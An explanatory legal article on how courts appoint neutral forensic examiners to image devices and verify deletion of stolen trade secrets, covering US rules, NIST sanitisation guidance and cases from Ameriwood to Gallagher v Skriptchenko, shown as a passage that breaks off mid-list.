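# Neutral forensic examiners and the verified destruction of stolen trade secrets and code

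## What a neutral forensic examiner does and where the court's power comes from

A neutral forensic examiner is a specialist in digital evidence who owes duties to a court, or to both sides of a lawsuit, rather than to a single client. The court appoints the examiner, or the two sides choose one together. In disputes over stolen trade secrets, the examiner usually searches the computers, phones and online accounts of whoever took the files, removes what belongs to the other side, and reports the findings to the court and the parties. Lawyers call this search and removal *remediation*. American courts have ordered forensic examinations in such disputes since at least 2006, often after an employee took a laptop full of documents to a competitor. Some of the newest orders cover AI agents and trained models.

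### Trade secrets, and why their owners want proof

Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), almost any business, scientific or technical information, including program code, can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Owners do not register trade secrets, and protection ends when the information is no longer secret.

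Misappropriation means acquiring a trade secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means such as theft, bribery or espionage. It also means disclosing or using a secret without consent, either after obtaining it improperly or in breach of a duty to protect it. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful, so two companies can honestly own similar documents, and similar files on a disk don't by themselves prove misappropriation. The statute doesn't list merely keeping a file as misappropriation, so an owner who learns that a former engineer still has old project files will often have to argue that there is a threat of future use.

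A winning plaintiff can get damages and an order barring the defendant from using or disclosing the secret. A defendant who breaches the order risks contempt, but someone has to notice the breach first, and the plaintiff cannot see inside a rival's systems. In *To Catch a Trade Secret Thief With Forensic Neutrals*, Garrie (2022) asks how the other side can verify that a purge required by a settlement or court order happened.

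Even an honest defendant may wrongly say that every copy is gone. Cundiff, Elkon and colleagues (2017), four lawyers and a consultant, point out in *Getting the Remedy Just Right* that email and other accounts now synchronise between devices, sometimes without the user knowing. A defendant who deletes the files without an examiner may also destroy the evidence of where they went. In *Panera v. Nettles* (2016), a federal court in Missouri drew a strong inference of irreparable harm after the defendant factory-reset a computer and deleted documents.

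Defendants can also gain from a verified removal. In *Free Country v. Drennen* (2016), a New York case that Cundiff and colleagues describe, a neutral expert found that one defendant had transferred nearly 50,000 of the plaintiff's files to his computers and cloud storage. The expert removed them within days. The judge was not persuaded that the defendant could have memorised gigabytes of business data in so short a time, and refused to bar him from soliciting the plaintiff's customers. The plaintiff could still return with evidence of misuse. The case ended soon afterwards.

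### Three kinds of expert

Three kinds of people may do forensic work in a case like this, and their reports deserve different amounts of trust. A *party expert* works for one side, even when a court order sets the task. A US court appoints a *special master* to handle a defined part of a case and report back.

| | Neutral examiner | Party expert | Special master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The court, or both sides together | One side | The court, sometimes from the parties' suggestions |
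| Who pays | Whoever the order or agreement names, often both sides | The side that hired the expert | One or more parties, or a fund under the court's control |
| Who sees the results | Usually both sides' lawyers, after a check for privileged material | The client's lawyers first; the other side sees what the rules or an order require | The court and the parties |
| Who receives the report | The court, both sides, or all of them | The client, and the court if the expert testifies or an order requires it | The judge |

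In practice these roles overlap. A special master has some of a judge's authority and can settle disputes about what the search should cover, but may know little about disks and so bring in an examiner. A defendant's own consultant may sign a certificate of deletion for the court while remaining a party expert. Cundiff and colleagues therefore want the court's order to specify who directs the work and whom the expert asks about a doubtful file. They also want it to specify how much the parties may learn about confidential material that the expert needs for the search but that has no bearing on the findings.

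Garrie argues that rival experts tend to become advocates, and that a single neutral examiner avoids the "battle of the experts" and the resulting rounds of briefing. He works as a neutral himself, and the article ran as sponsored content, so he may overstate the savings. The case for a neutral largely holds without them, because a plaintiff's expert who searched a competitor's disks would see the competitor's own secrets, and a plaintiff has little reason to rely on the defendant's expert.

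### Where the court's power comes from

Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs special masters. A judge may appoint one to perform any duties the parties consent to, to conduct trial proceedings and make findings of fact in limited circumstances, and to handle matters before or after trial that no available judge can handle effectively and in time. Checking whether a defendant has obeyed an injunction fits the last category. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's summary of the rule in *Masters—United States*, the appointing order sets out the master's duties and their limits, when the master may speak to one side alone, how the court will review the findings, and the master's pay. If a party objects to a finding of fact, the judge normally decides the issue afresh.

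Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers court-appointed expert witnesses. The judge may appoint someone the parties agree on or choose independently, as long as the expert consents. The expert must tell the parties about any findings, and each party may question the expert under oath before trial and cross-examine the expert at trial. In an ordinary civil case, the parties pay in whatever shares the court directs. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, traces the power to appoint to both this rule and a court's inherent power to do what its decisions require. Judges seldom use Rule 706, and another study by the Center examined why. The rule is also a slightly awkward fit for remediation, because its drafters had in mind a witness who gives an opinion, while a remediation examiner also changes what is on the defendant's machines.

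Neither rule alone gives anyone authority to delete a file. A court needs its power to grant injunctions to order that. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added a civil claim for trade secret owners to Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Under § 1836(b)(3)(A), a court may enjoin actual or threatened misappropriation and may also require "affirmative actions" to protect the secret. An order to hand devices to an examiner and have files removed from them fits naturally under those words. The Act covers misappropriation only if some act of it took place on or after May 11, 2016. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, contains a similar power, so courts have a comparable basis for such orders in older cases and state claims.

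The 2016 Act also created a harsher tool, seizure without notice to the defendant, for "extraordinary circumstances" only. Among other things, the judge must find that:

- an ordinary injunction would be inadequate because the defendant would evade it;
- the defendant actually possesses both the secret and the property to be seized;
- the defendant, if warned, would destroy, move or hide the material.

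A federal officer carries out the seizure, and the plaintiff and the plaintiff's agents may not take part. If the officers ask for help, the court may let in a technical expert who is unaffiliated with the plaintiff and has signed a court-approved non-disclosure agreement. The court takes custody of the seized material. Storage devices may not be connected to a network without both sides' consent until a hearing, which must normally take place within seven days of the order. The court may appoint a special master "to locate and isolate" the stolen information and help return everything else. Anyone with a claimed interest in the material may ask the court to encrypt it. The statute does not assign the special master the task of destroying the stolen information, and the word "destroy" occurs only once in § 1836(b), in reference to what a defendant might do.

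Congress told the Federal Judicial Center to write guidance on these seizures, which Lau (2017) provides in *Trade Secret Seizure Best Practices*. Lau recommends that courts use the United States marshal by default. When filing the application, the plaintiff should nominate as many technical experts as the job needs and preferably explain how they can finish at the seizure sites within eight hours. The officers may not be able to recognise the target files, and those who can may lack authority to help, because their help could amount to a public subsidy for private litigation. Lau also recommends that the court limit sensitive disclosures to the lawyers from the outset, before the parties have had a chance to negotiate a protective order. The guide also covers substitute custodians, shielded enclosures that cut a device off from radio signals, and the suggestions a plaintiff may not make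 about the choice of special master.

Lau's guidance covers the stages up to the seizure hearing and draws on what was then a small number of cases. Cundiff and colleagues are much more useful on the later work of searching and removing. Their main warning is about plaintiffs who confuse discovery with remediation. Discovery obliges a party to preserve and produce relevant evidence, subject to objections, whereas remediation takes information away from someone and so calls on the court's equitable powers. A plaintiff who asks early for an expert to "remove" all trade secrets from a defendant's laptop assumes that everyone agrees what the secrets are, that the expert can recognise them, and that nobody will dispute any particular file. Cundiff and colleagues suggest a safer first order, which only preserves images of the devices and leaves removal until the parties agree a procedure or the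 court has evidence.

### From the list of devices to the forensic image

An examination begins with the *search scope*, the list of devices, accounts, servers and repositories that the examiner may search. Phones, flash drives and cloud accounts are obvious candidates. Cundiff and colleagues add harder ones: a family computer, the shared drive of a new employer that is not a party to the case, and backup tapes that the company will routinely overwrite anyway. The scope can extend to a company's whole network, and each addition brings in more people with a right to object.

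Next the examiner makes a *forensic image* of each device, a complete copy that includes deleted and hidden areas. Switching on a laptop and browsing its folders would alter dates and overwrite data, so examiners usually connect the drive through a write blocker, hardware that allows data to be read from the drive but not written to it. Examiners often cannot make a complete copy of a phone or cloud account, so they have to work from whatever the phone or the provider will export.

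The image matters because ordinary deletion removes very little. On a conventional hard drive, deleting a file typically marks its entry in the disk's index of file locations as unused and its space as free, but the contents remain until other data overwrites them. Forensic software can read that space directly and recover whole files or fragments. Solid-state drives are less predictable, since many of them clear freed space on their own soon after a deletion. So recovering a file is good evidence that it was once on the drive, but failing to recover one is rather weak evidence that it was never there.

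An image also holds traces of copying. Windows normally records the make and serial number of a USB storage device and when someone connected it. When a user opens a document, Windows may create a shortcut that records the document's name, its dates and the drive it came from, and that shortcut can remain after the user unplugs the drive. A file whose creation date on a disk is later than its last modification date probably came from somewhere else. Logs from cloud programs and web browsers can show uploads.

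Most of this is inference, because Windows by default keeps no simple list of every file a user copied to a USB stick, and a person can reset the clock, clear the records or use another machine. The traces are very good at showing that the device list was incomplete. If a laptop holds the serial number of a flash drive that nobody has handed over, the examiner can ask for that specific drive.

### Comparing files with what the plaintiff lost

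The examiner now needs a *reference set*, which consists of the known stolen files or descriptions of them. The best tool for finding exact copies is a *hash value*, a short number that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 formula always produces 256 bits, written as 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so in practice two different files will never share one by accident. The examiner computes the hash of every file on the image and checks it against the hashes from the reference set. The examiner also compares the hashes of the original drive and the image to show that the image is faithful.

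The same sensitivity is a weakness in a search. The SHA-256 value of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and an examiner could not tell from the two values that the texts are related. Renaming a file does not change its hash, because the name is not part of the contents. Adding a space to a line of source code or compressing the file does change it, and saving a document again in a word processor often will. An examiner who searches by hash alone will miss a stolen file that has been edited even slightly.

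Searching for file names and distinctive phrases, or using software that scores similarity, catches some of what hashes miss but also produces false alarms. Cundiff and colleagues give the example of a search for everything that carries the plaintiff's name or went through its mail system. That search flags an employee's message about being late to collect a child from soccer practice, but misses a secret pasted into a new document. They add that even an exact match does not prove that the file was stolen, since the defendant may have it from a legitimate source. Someone therefore has to teach the examiner what the secret is, and the court ultimately has to rule on the disputed hits.

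Before the plaintiff sees any hits, the defendant's lawyers usually review them for privilege, the protection for confidential communications between lawyer and client. Without this review, the plaintiff might read the defendant's legal strategy. The lawyers withhold what qualifies and list it so that the plaintiff can challenge the claim. A typical order also provides that showing privileged material to the examiner does not waive the protection.

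### Quarantine and deletion

*Quarantine* comes before deletion. The examiner moves the matching files out of the defendant's reach or takes the whole device out of service, which can be simpler when a single file is hard to delete securely. The parties can agree to this without conceding that the files are trade secrets. Quarantine sometimes resolves much of the dispute. In *American Airlines v. Imhof* (2009), the defendant worked with his lawyers to recover and quarantine the files after the airline sued, and the court declined to restrict his activities. If the order also requires deletion, the examiner or another custodian normally keeps a sealed copy as evidence.

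How thoroughly a deletion works depends on the method. The usual American reference is Special Publication 800-88 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current second revision replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) treats erasure as a matter of degree: to sanitise a storage medium is to make access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The revision leaves most technical detail to outside standards such as IEEE 2883, and keeps its own detailed advice for encryption keys. In the July 2025 draft that preceded the final text, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, distinguish three methods:

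- *Clear* replaces the data in every location that a user can address, typically by overwriting it. This protects against simple recovery through the device's normal interface.
- *Purge* makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, and leaves the device potentially reusable.
- *Destroy* does the same and leaves the device unable to store anything, for instance by melting or incinerating it.

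Dragging a file to the trash and emptying it achieves none of these. Overwriting is better but can miss data on flash memory, because the drive spreads data across spare cells that the user cannot reach. In Chandramouli and Hibbard's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity but only 900 available to the user, and old data may be anywhere in the full 1,024. They advise against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times (as many as 39 in some schemes) and recommend a purge or physical destruction instead.

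*Cryptographic erase* destroys the encryption key of a drive that has encrypted everything from the start, leaving only unreadable data. This can take a fraction of a second. Chandramouli and Hibbard think it may be the only workable form of purge for cloud storage, where the customer never touches the physical disks. It works only if all the sensitive data was encrypted before it reached the drive and every copy of the key is destroyed, including any in a backup or with a third party. Anyone who holds a surviving key can still read whatever encrypted data remains.

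Two features of this guidance limit its use to a court. It assumes that an organisation knows where its sensitive information is, which is what the parties dispute in a trade secret case. It also favours wiping a whole device over wiping part of it, because data may have spilled into areas that ordinary commands cannot reach. But remediation nearly always removes only the plaintiff's files, and the defendant keeps the laptop and the personal files on it.

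### Checking again, and the report

After deletion the examiner repeats the search, ideally on a fresh image, because a deletion program can report success even as a synchronised account restores the file. A *clean search* finds none of the material it looked for, and is only as reliable as its scope and reference set. Cundiff and colleagues raise the possibility of repeating inspections during a long case as better tools appear.

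The report should then list what the examiner searched and how, what matched, what happened to each match, and which devices were missing or unreadable. Commentators disagree about how much an examiner can guarantee. Garrie writes that a neutral can ensure "actual, complete and continuing compliance", and in an earlier blog post offered injured parties reassurance that their secrets "have been fully purged". Cundiff and colleagues are more cautious, writing that a forensic expert can often establish only whether information exists and where, and may not be able to judge whether anyone misused it. Their caution seems closer to what the techniques can support, because a search of ten devices cannot rule out the existence of an eleventh. They also doubt that, once someone has mixed the stolen information into other work, an examiner can "unscramble" it to the satisfaction of the parties and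 the court without guidance from the judge. They recommend a conference with the judge straight after the first review, to decide which questions still need evidence from witnesses and documents.

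## Ameriwood v. Liberman and Genworth v. McMullan: imaging the devices of former employees

In December 2006 a federal court in Missouri set out a procedure for examining former employees' computers, and judges in Connecticut and Ohio later borrowed it. Ameriwood Industries had sued several former employees and the company they had just formed. It alleged that while still working there they had forwarded customer information and other trade secrets to their personal email accounts, and that they had sabotaged its business relationships and diverted the business to themselves.

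Ameriwood asked for the original or a complete copy of every hard drive that three named people had used since May 2005, including any in their homes. According to *Court Orders Mirror Imaging of Defendants' Hard Drives*, an account of the ruling by the law firm K&L Gates, the defendants objected that the request was overbroad and burdensome. They also said they had already disclosed the information and had never refused to search for it.

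Under a recent amendment to the federal rules, a party can resist producing electronic data by showing that it is not reasonably accessible because of the burden or cost. The defendants showed this with affidavits about the cost of copying drives and recovering deleted files. But a court may still order production for good cause, and the court found good cause here. Ameriwood's claims were closely tied to the computers, since the defendants had allegedly used them to take the secrets, and there was reason to doubt that the defendants had produced everything.

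The doubt about whether the defendants had produced everything rested on one email, which an employee wrote to Samsung, a customer, while still working for Ameriwood. Ameriwood filed a copy with the court, and the defendants did not dispute that they had failed to produce it. Other emails they had not produced might still be on the drives, deleted or not. The drives might also show where the files had gone and whether anyone had copied them to portable media or tried to scrub the machines.

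### Three steps, and who saw what

A later ruling that copied the procedure, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Genworth Financial Wealth Management, Inc. v. McMullan* (2010), sets out the three steps:

1. *Imaging.* The parties chose an expert, who worked under a confidentiality agreement, copied the defendants' equipment at a time that would not disrupt them, and reported in detail which equipment they had produced.
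2. *Recovery.* From the images the expert recovered all the documents, emails, presentations and other files available, including deleted ones. The expert gave them in searchable form to the defendants' lawyers and told the plaintiff that this had happened.
3. *Disclosure.* The defendants' lawyers went through the recovered files, handed over whatever was relevant and not privileged, and logged what they withheld as privileged.

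Only the expert had a complete image of each drive. The defendants' lawyers received everything the expert could recover, and Ameriwood saw only what those lawyers released and a log of what they withheld. Ameriwood paid for the imaging and recovery, and had not objected to doing so.

The court let the defendants' side filter the results even though it had just found reason to doubt that side's earlier production, but an outside expert now held the same files. A lawyer who left out an incriminating email in December 2006 could not count on it disappearing, because the expert's image would still contain it. The arrangement still depends on the lawyers' judgement about relevance, and the plaintiff has little way to challenge the omission of a file it does not suspect exists.

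Two months later both sides asked the court to clarify the order. According to K&L Gates' *Ameriwood Indus., Inc. v. Liberman* (2007), the court approved search terms that the parties had agreed on, but refused Ameriwood's request for a list of the "hits" they produced. It also granted a joint request that the expert report on four aspects of the defendants' computer use: erasure or defragmentation software, portable storage, mass deletions, and large gaps in the contents of the files. This addition was useful because an expert can report on all four without showing the plaintiff any documents, so the privilege review has little bearing on them.

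### What the examination revealed about wiping

The defendants had run the disk-scrubbing program Window Washer on the hard drives days before they were due to hand them to the expert, and had also deleted files en masse. According to K&L Gates' *Ameriwood Ind., Inc. v. Liberman*, the court found on July 3, 2007 that they had acted intentionally, with serious disregard for the judicial process, and had prejudiced Ameriwood's case. It entered a default judgment, so Ameriwood won on liability without having to prove it and a jury would decide only the damages. Ameriwood had agreed in December to pay for the examination, but the defendants now had to pay the expert's fees, along with Ameriwood's costs and lawyers' fees for the forensic work and the sanctions motions.

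Scrubbing programs overwrite what they remove, so an examiner often cannot recover the files. Evidence that the program ran usually survives, such as the program itself, Windows' records of what a user launched, stretches of disk filled with meaningless data, or a gap of several months in a mailbox. This evidence can also show precisely when the deletion happened. *Order Granting Plaintiffs Motion for Sanctions* describes a forensic firm that, while preparing to run court-ordered searches, found that someone had used a tool called Eraser to delete about 70,000 files in April 2008, during discovery. On a second computer, someone had begun moving mail folders to the recycle bin at 2:08 a.m. on October 24, 2008, the day after the parties' stipulated order.

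Such findings establish that data is gone and roughly when it was lost, but seldom what it was. Judges have disagreed about how severely to punish a defendant for destroying data that nobody can now read. K&L Gates' digests of three other trade secret cases show the range. In *APC Filtration, Inc. v. Becker* (2007), the defendant drove 20 miles to leave his computer in a construction site dumpster within days of learning of the lawsuit. The court found bad faith but thought default too severe because he had not "incurably" damaged the plaintiff's claims. Instead, it treated certain facts as proven and made him pay fees. In *Network Sys. Architects Corp. v. Dimitruk* (2007), a Massachusetts state court called the use of a file shredder "egregious" but also refused default. It dismissed the defendants' counterclaims and ordered them to produce a hard drive for further examination. In *Gentex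 Corp. v. Sutter* (2011), a Pennsylvania federal court entered default against the employees who had used scrubbing software and destroyed CD-ROMs, but did not sanction the defendant company because it was still unclear whether the company had taken part.

Courts can still enter default judgment against a party that destroys evidence. CloudNine's *Appeals Court Upholds Default Judgment for Discovery Violations* describes a 2016 Minnesota case, unrelated to trade secrets, in which a party wiped more than 20,000 files from a laptop hours before handing it over. Under the federal rule, as stated in *TLS Management Marketing Services LLC v. Mardis Financial Services Inc* (2021), people must preserve data they know or should know may be relevant to a lawsuit, and a court can enter default against someone who loses it in bad faith.

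For an owner who mainly wants its secrets back, a win on liability is a poor substitute. A defendant who wipes a drive has in a sense done the remediation, perhaps more thoroughly than an examiner would have. But Ameriwood, despite its win, may have known less about where its customer data was than if the defendants had left the drives alone.

### Genworth: a neutral because the court did not believe the defendants

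The Connecticut case began when employees of Genworth Financial Wealth Management left between late June and early August 2009 to set up a rival firm, TJT Capital. Genworth alleged that before leaving they had obtained DVD copies of a database with clients' names, contact details, portfolio histories and notes, and had used it to solicit hundreds of clients. The defendants said they had found the clients through memory and internet searches. Judge Vanessa Bryant found this hard to believe given the volume of the data and its idiosyncratic details.

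Genworth's lawyers told the defendants in August 2009 to preserve their electronic records. The defendants later produced no email and neither of the new firm's client databases, and their lawyer conceded that they did not intend to image anything. Genworth asked the court for a neutral expert on February 5, 2010. A week later, the defendants had their own consultant image the new firm's devices and some business laptops.

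Two discoveries at the April hearing decided the matter. Charles Schwab, which held assets for TJT's clients, had produced emails under subpoena. In them, Timothy McMullan, TJT's principal, and a colleague sent Schwab Genworth client data while they still worked for Genworth. They had used a personal account and computer, and had not produced the emails themselves. McMullan then testified that he had thrown that computer, including its hard drive, in a trash can after a lawyer told him he had no right to the data on it. Genworth's lawyers showed that he had sent Schwab emails from the same computer after the date he claimed to have discarded it. Bryant concluded that he had testified falsely about at least one device. She wrote that even if he had thrown the computer out as he said, the timing showed "a consciousness of wrongdoing".

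She gave no credit for the consultant's images. As far as anyone knew, the copies were sound, but the defendants had chosen business computers that nobody had used during the period of the alleged copying. She thought they had hired the consultant as an "end run" around discovery.

Bryant's order of June 1, 2010 followed Ameriwood closely:

- The parties had until June 11 to agree on a neutral expert and a confidentiality agreement and submit the name for her approval. Otherwise she would appoint someone herself.
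- The defendants had to make all relevant equipment available by June 18, personal devices included, and provide a detailed report of it.
- The expert had to recover and organise the files, and give them to the defendants' lawyers by July 9 with notice to Genworth.
- The defendants' lawyers had until July 30 to review them, produce what was relevant, and log what they withheld.

The defendants had argued that they could not afford an expert, even though they had just hired one. Bryant ordered them to pay 80% of the neutral's cost and Genworth to pay 20%, because the defendants' "apparent deceit" and destruction of evidence had made a neutral necessary. Bryant also ordered them to pay Genworth's legal fees for the motion.

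Bryant's order in Genworth has two gaps. It relied on the defendants to list their equipment, though she had just found them untruthful about it, whereas in Ameriwood the expert made the list. It also did not instruct the expert to report on erasure software, mass deletions or portable drives, as the Missouri court had done in its clarification. In addition, no neutral examiner could image a computer that had been thrown away. Genworth had learned from Schwab's records that this computer was important, so an outsider's files were a better check on the device list than any examination of the surviving devices could have been.

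### Privacy and privilege

A complete copy of someone's hard drive contains much that is irrelevant to the lawsuit, and Ohio state courts have been especially reluctant to order one. The leading decision came from an employment case in which Duane Bennett, a manager, sued the telecoms company Citynet for age discrimination. Citynet repeatedly claimed to have produced every document he asked for, but its general counsel then admitted at a hearing that it had held some back. The trial court ordered Citynet to give Bennett forensic copies of its three top executives' drives, allowing it to redact privileged material and mark certain personal information for his lawyers' eyes only.

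On appeal, Klatt (2009), in *Bennett v. Martin*, agreed that Citynet's conduct justified imaging but rejected the procedure. Before ordering imaging, a court has to weigh privacy and confidentiality against the need for imaging. It should consider whether the other side has withheld information, whether it is unable or unwilling to search for that information, and how fully it has complied so far. Even a party that has behaved badly keeps some protection, and the executives' drives held business plans, customer passwords, network designs and employees' bank records. Bennett by then worked for a direct competitor. Klatt urged the trial court to adopt a protocol like Ameriwood's. Under such a protocol, an independent expert bound by a confidentiality order makes the image and retrieves responsive files, normally using the plaintiff's search terms, and the defendant's lawyers then remove privileged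 material.

Another Ohio appeals court applied the test to a trade secret dispute. Fasteners for Retail, which sells products for store shelving displays, accused former executives of taking its secrets to a competitor. It claimed they had destroyed evidence, pointing out that one had replaced a computer's hard drive the day before the suit began. The trial court's one-sentence order required the defendants to produce their hard drives. The appeals court reversed that order in *Fasteners For Retail, Inc. v. DeJohn* (Kilbane, 2014). The record did not show the required history of non-compliance by the defendants, the company had itself been slow to produce documents, and the trial court had set no protocol.

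I think there's a real cost to this rule.

A plaintiff may have to wait months for proof that the defendant is hiding something, but Ameriwood's defendants needed only a few days to run Window Washer. Cundiff and colleagues suggest a first order that only preserves the evidence. This avoids most of the problem, because a sealed copy in a neutral examiner's safe exposes very little of the defendant's data.

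Some protocols use both sides' experts in place of a neutral. In a federal case in Ohio, Dean Umina had kept a hard drive from his former employer, List Industries, and admitted in other proceedings that he had used at least one of its documents while working for a competing locker company. List wanted to know whether he had opened, copied or altered others, which the text of the documents would not show. The drive held more than a million files, by the defendants' account, including tax records, messages to his lawyers and photographs of his children. List argued that he had brought this on himself by mixing its files with his own. Ovington (2019), in *List Industries v. Umina*, did not accept that his conduct could justify an unfettered search, and ordered seven steps:

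1. The defendants' expert images the drive and two computers, and the defendants preserve the images.
2. That expert removes confidential personal information from the images and tells List how.
3. List's expert gets access to the devices.
4. List's expert makes a second set of images.
5. List's expert goes over the findings in confidence with the defendants before List sees any of them.
6. The defendants mark irrelevant material for deletion and log what they claim as privileged. List's expert removes the privileged material and gives List the rest.
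7. List's expert explains to the defendants how the removal worked.

Read literally, the second step protects privacy less than it seems to, because the defendants' expert removes personal files from only one set of images. List's expert then copies the original devices, which still contain those files. Umina's privacy therefore depends mostly on List's expert disclosing nothing until the defendants have reviewed the findings.

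### Dividing the work between a neutral and a party expert

A neutral can also make the copies and leave the analysis to someone else. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina's *Univar, Inc. v. Thanos*, an order of October 2017 that followed a request for protection by a company called Chem-Solv, had a neutral firm image the defendant's devices. The plaintiff's own expert then compiled indexes from the images. These covered:

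- files containing the search terms, with their locations and the four dates that the Windows file system keeps for each;
- emails and text messages, by sender, recipient and date, with the subject lines of the emails;
- external drives, webmail accounts and cloud activity;
- system files that recorded someone opening, moving, copying or deleting a file.

Lawyers for both sides received the indexes, and the plaintiff picked the files it wanted. The defendant had a week to object to each one. The plaintiff received any file the defendant did not object to, while a disputed file was withheld until the parties agreed or the court ruled.

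This gave the plaintiff far more access than Ameriwood got. Ameriwood could not get even a list of search hits, whereas Univar's lawyers could see an email's subject line before the defendant could object, even if the email was to a lawyer. That access let the plaintiff look for suspicious file names or flash drives that the defendant's lawyers might have missed. The neutral guaranteed that the copies were accurate but gave no independent view of their contents.

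### From gathering evidence to checking deletion

All the orders discussed so far required the examiner to find evidence. None required the examiner to permanently remove the plaintiff's files from the defendant's machines, so an examiner who followed these orders exactly could return a laptop with every stolen document still on it.

Verifying a deletion uses the same tools as gathering evidence but requires a more complete search. An examiner gathering evidence works from an image made before anyone deletes anything, and finding ten of a hundred stolen files can greatly help the plaintiff. To verify a deletion, the examiner has to search again afterward, and missing even one copy defeats the purpose. Someone also has to hold the earlier image as evidence.

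California's Santa Clara County Superior Court dealt with that last problem in *Trace3, LLC v. Sycomp A Technology Company, Inc* in August 2023. Trace3 had sued Sycomp and several individuals, and the court wanted the individuals' devices imaged and then returned "with instructions to delete all Trace3 information". The court largely adopted the individuals' proposed protocol because it was less intrusive, but made two changes. Trace3 did not have to rely on earlier images, because a neutral working under the court's authority might not have made them. The individuals also had to declare under oath, within three calendar days of getting their devices back, that they had deleted all of Trace3's confidential information. The neutral kept the images. The judge took no position on whether, how or when anyone would search them, and encouraged the parties to work that out.

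Nobody in this arrangement checks the deletion. The individuals decide what counts as Trace3's information, delete it and swear that they have done so. The neutral examiner's images show the devices as they were before the deletion, so even a full search of the images could not confirm that the files were deleted. The images make a false declaration riskier, because Trace3 could later learn exactly what had been on each device and ask for a new inspection. An English court had gone further in *Gallagher v. Skriptchenko*, ordering deletion before trial with an expert to carry it out.

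In *Covetrus v. Taffere*, decided in Maine in December 2025, the examiner does the deleting. Aman Taffere had refused to return a company laptop when he left Covetrus. He told its human resources department that he had hundreds of screenshots of its confidential information and threatened to disclose them. In September the court ordered him to return the laptop, barred him from using or sharing the material, and told him to declare where he had put any copies. He eventually described screenshots of chats and customer emails taken on his iPhone between about March and June 2025, and images captured on the laptop and emailed to his personal Gmail account. He said he had taken the iPhone screenshots to get legal advice and document his concerns.

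In *Covetrus Inc. v. Taffere*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, Covetrus asked for Taffere's iPhone and Gmail account to be sent for imaging and purging to Stroz Friedberg, the forensic firm already appointed in the case. Taffere replied that this was overbroad and that ordinary discovery would do. Chief Judge Lance Walker gave each side part of what it wanted. He held that imaging the whole phone and account would be disproportionate, at least where the defendant "has openly acknowledged" the material and "has not engaged in subterfuge". But Taffere had a contractual duty to give the material up and had suggested no lawful use for it. While he kept it, he might do something rash or careless with it and cause harm he could not afford to pay for. Walker therefore treated its removal as more than a discovery question.

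Stroz Friedberg, the examiner, was to look for screenshots and similar captures from March to June 2025, learn from them what the material looked like, and then search for similar images from March 2024, when Taffere joined Covetrus, up to the day of the examination. It would keep copies to produce to Covetrus, purge the originals, and copy nothing else from the phone or the account. The search excluded videos because Taffere said they had captured only sound. Covetrus would pay for now, and could ask at the end of the case to have Taffere bear the cost.

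Hash values would have been of little use here, because a screenshot is a new file that matches nothing on the company's servers. The examiner has to recognise the material by eye, starting from the defendant's own description, so the search depends on how candid Taffere is about where he put things. The order covers one phone and one email account but does not mention any cloud backup of the phone, and a search for image files might miss the PDF copies that he had made from his screenshots for court filings. Covetrus may ask the examiner for a declaration describing the examination, copying and purging, but Walker did not order a second search after the purge.

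## Gallagher v. Skriptchenko: deletion ordered before trial

In February 2016, Mrs Justice Slade of the High Court in London ordered an expert to delete the Arthur J Gallagher insurance group's information from a competitor's computers before any trial. Neither side's barrister had found an earlier case that supported such an order, which came nearly ten years before the Maine court sent Taffere's phone for purging. The facts come from the judgment, *Arthur J Gallagher Services (UK) Ltd And Ors v Alexandre Skriptchenko* (2016), in which Mrs Justice Slade worked from written evidence and stressed that she was making no findings of fact.

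Alexandre Skriptchenko left Gallagher in July 2014 and joined Portsoken in about February 2015. Portsoken was a new broker, and several of its directors were former Gallagher people. That summer Gallagher learned that Skriptchenko had taken a client list. He and Portsoken admitted this, and also that Portsoken had loaded the list onto an electronic platform and used it to approach more than 300 of Gallagher's clients.

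On 28 July 2015 the two defendants consented to an order that already included some deletion. They had eight days to hand over every document belonging to Gallagher. Skriptchenko had to give his devices to Gallagher's forensic expert, cooperate in deleting Gallagher's information from them, and swear an affidavit identifying what he had taken, how he had used it and whom he had contacted using it. Portsoken had to let the same expert search its systems for Gallagher's information and anything derived from it.

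By November the defendants had disclosed about 4,000 documents, and Gallagher did not accuse them of breaking the order. But the documents showed more people using Gallagher's information, and using it for recruitment consultants' insurance as well. The original claim concerned insurance for property professionals such as letting agents and surveyors. In an email of May 2014, a Portsoken director thanked a colleague for some statistics and warned that putting them in a presentation would breach confidentiality. He suggested keeping them "in our back pocket" to show to interested parties "on a nudge nudge wink wink basis". Six weeks later another director wrote that he understood Portsoken's rates were designed to be cheaper than those of Gallagher's recruitment unit.

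Both emails were sent before Skriptchenko joined Portsoken. An expert searching only for his client list would have had no reason to pick them out.

Gallagher added five defendants to the case and applied to have all the defendants' computers imaged, searched and cleared of its information. The defendants promised not to use the information in the meantime.

### The argument over timing

Paul Nicholls, for Gallagher, argued that the company would very probably win at trial because the defendants had admitted taking and using confidential information. He said money would not adequately compensate Gallagher, because nobody could easily work out what a competitor had gained from knowing a client's renewal date and price. He added that Gallagher could afford to compensate the defendants if the order proved wrong, and that the expert would keep copies from which to restore any file deleted by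 mistake.

Robert Weekes, who represented all the defendants except one who had no lawyer, accepted that a court could order a search after the trial but objected to doing it sooner. He argued that the order would be unprecedented, and that there was no evidence that his clients had broken the July order, or had held or used Gallagher's information since. He also argued that it would cost too much, given that Portsoken's profits were small, Gallagher had not put a figure on its losses despite requests, and disputes over individual documents would turn into separate litigation. Nicholls replied that the defendants had brought the expense on themselves.

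English law calls an order like this a mandatory interim injunction, because it makes a party do something before trial instead of merely forbidding something. Slade applied four principles from *Nottingham Building Society v Eurodynamics* (1993):

- The overriding aim is the course with the least risk of injustice if it turns out to be wrong.
- An order to take positive steps may carry more of that risk than an order that preserves the status quo.
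- The risk shrinks if the judge feels "a high degree of assurance" that the claimant will establish its right at trial.
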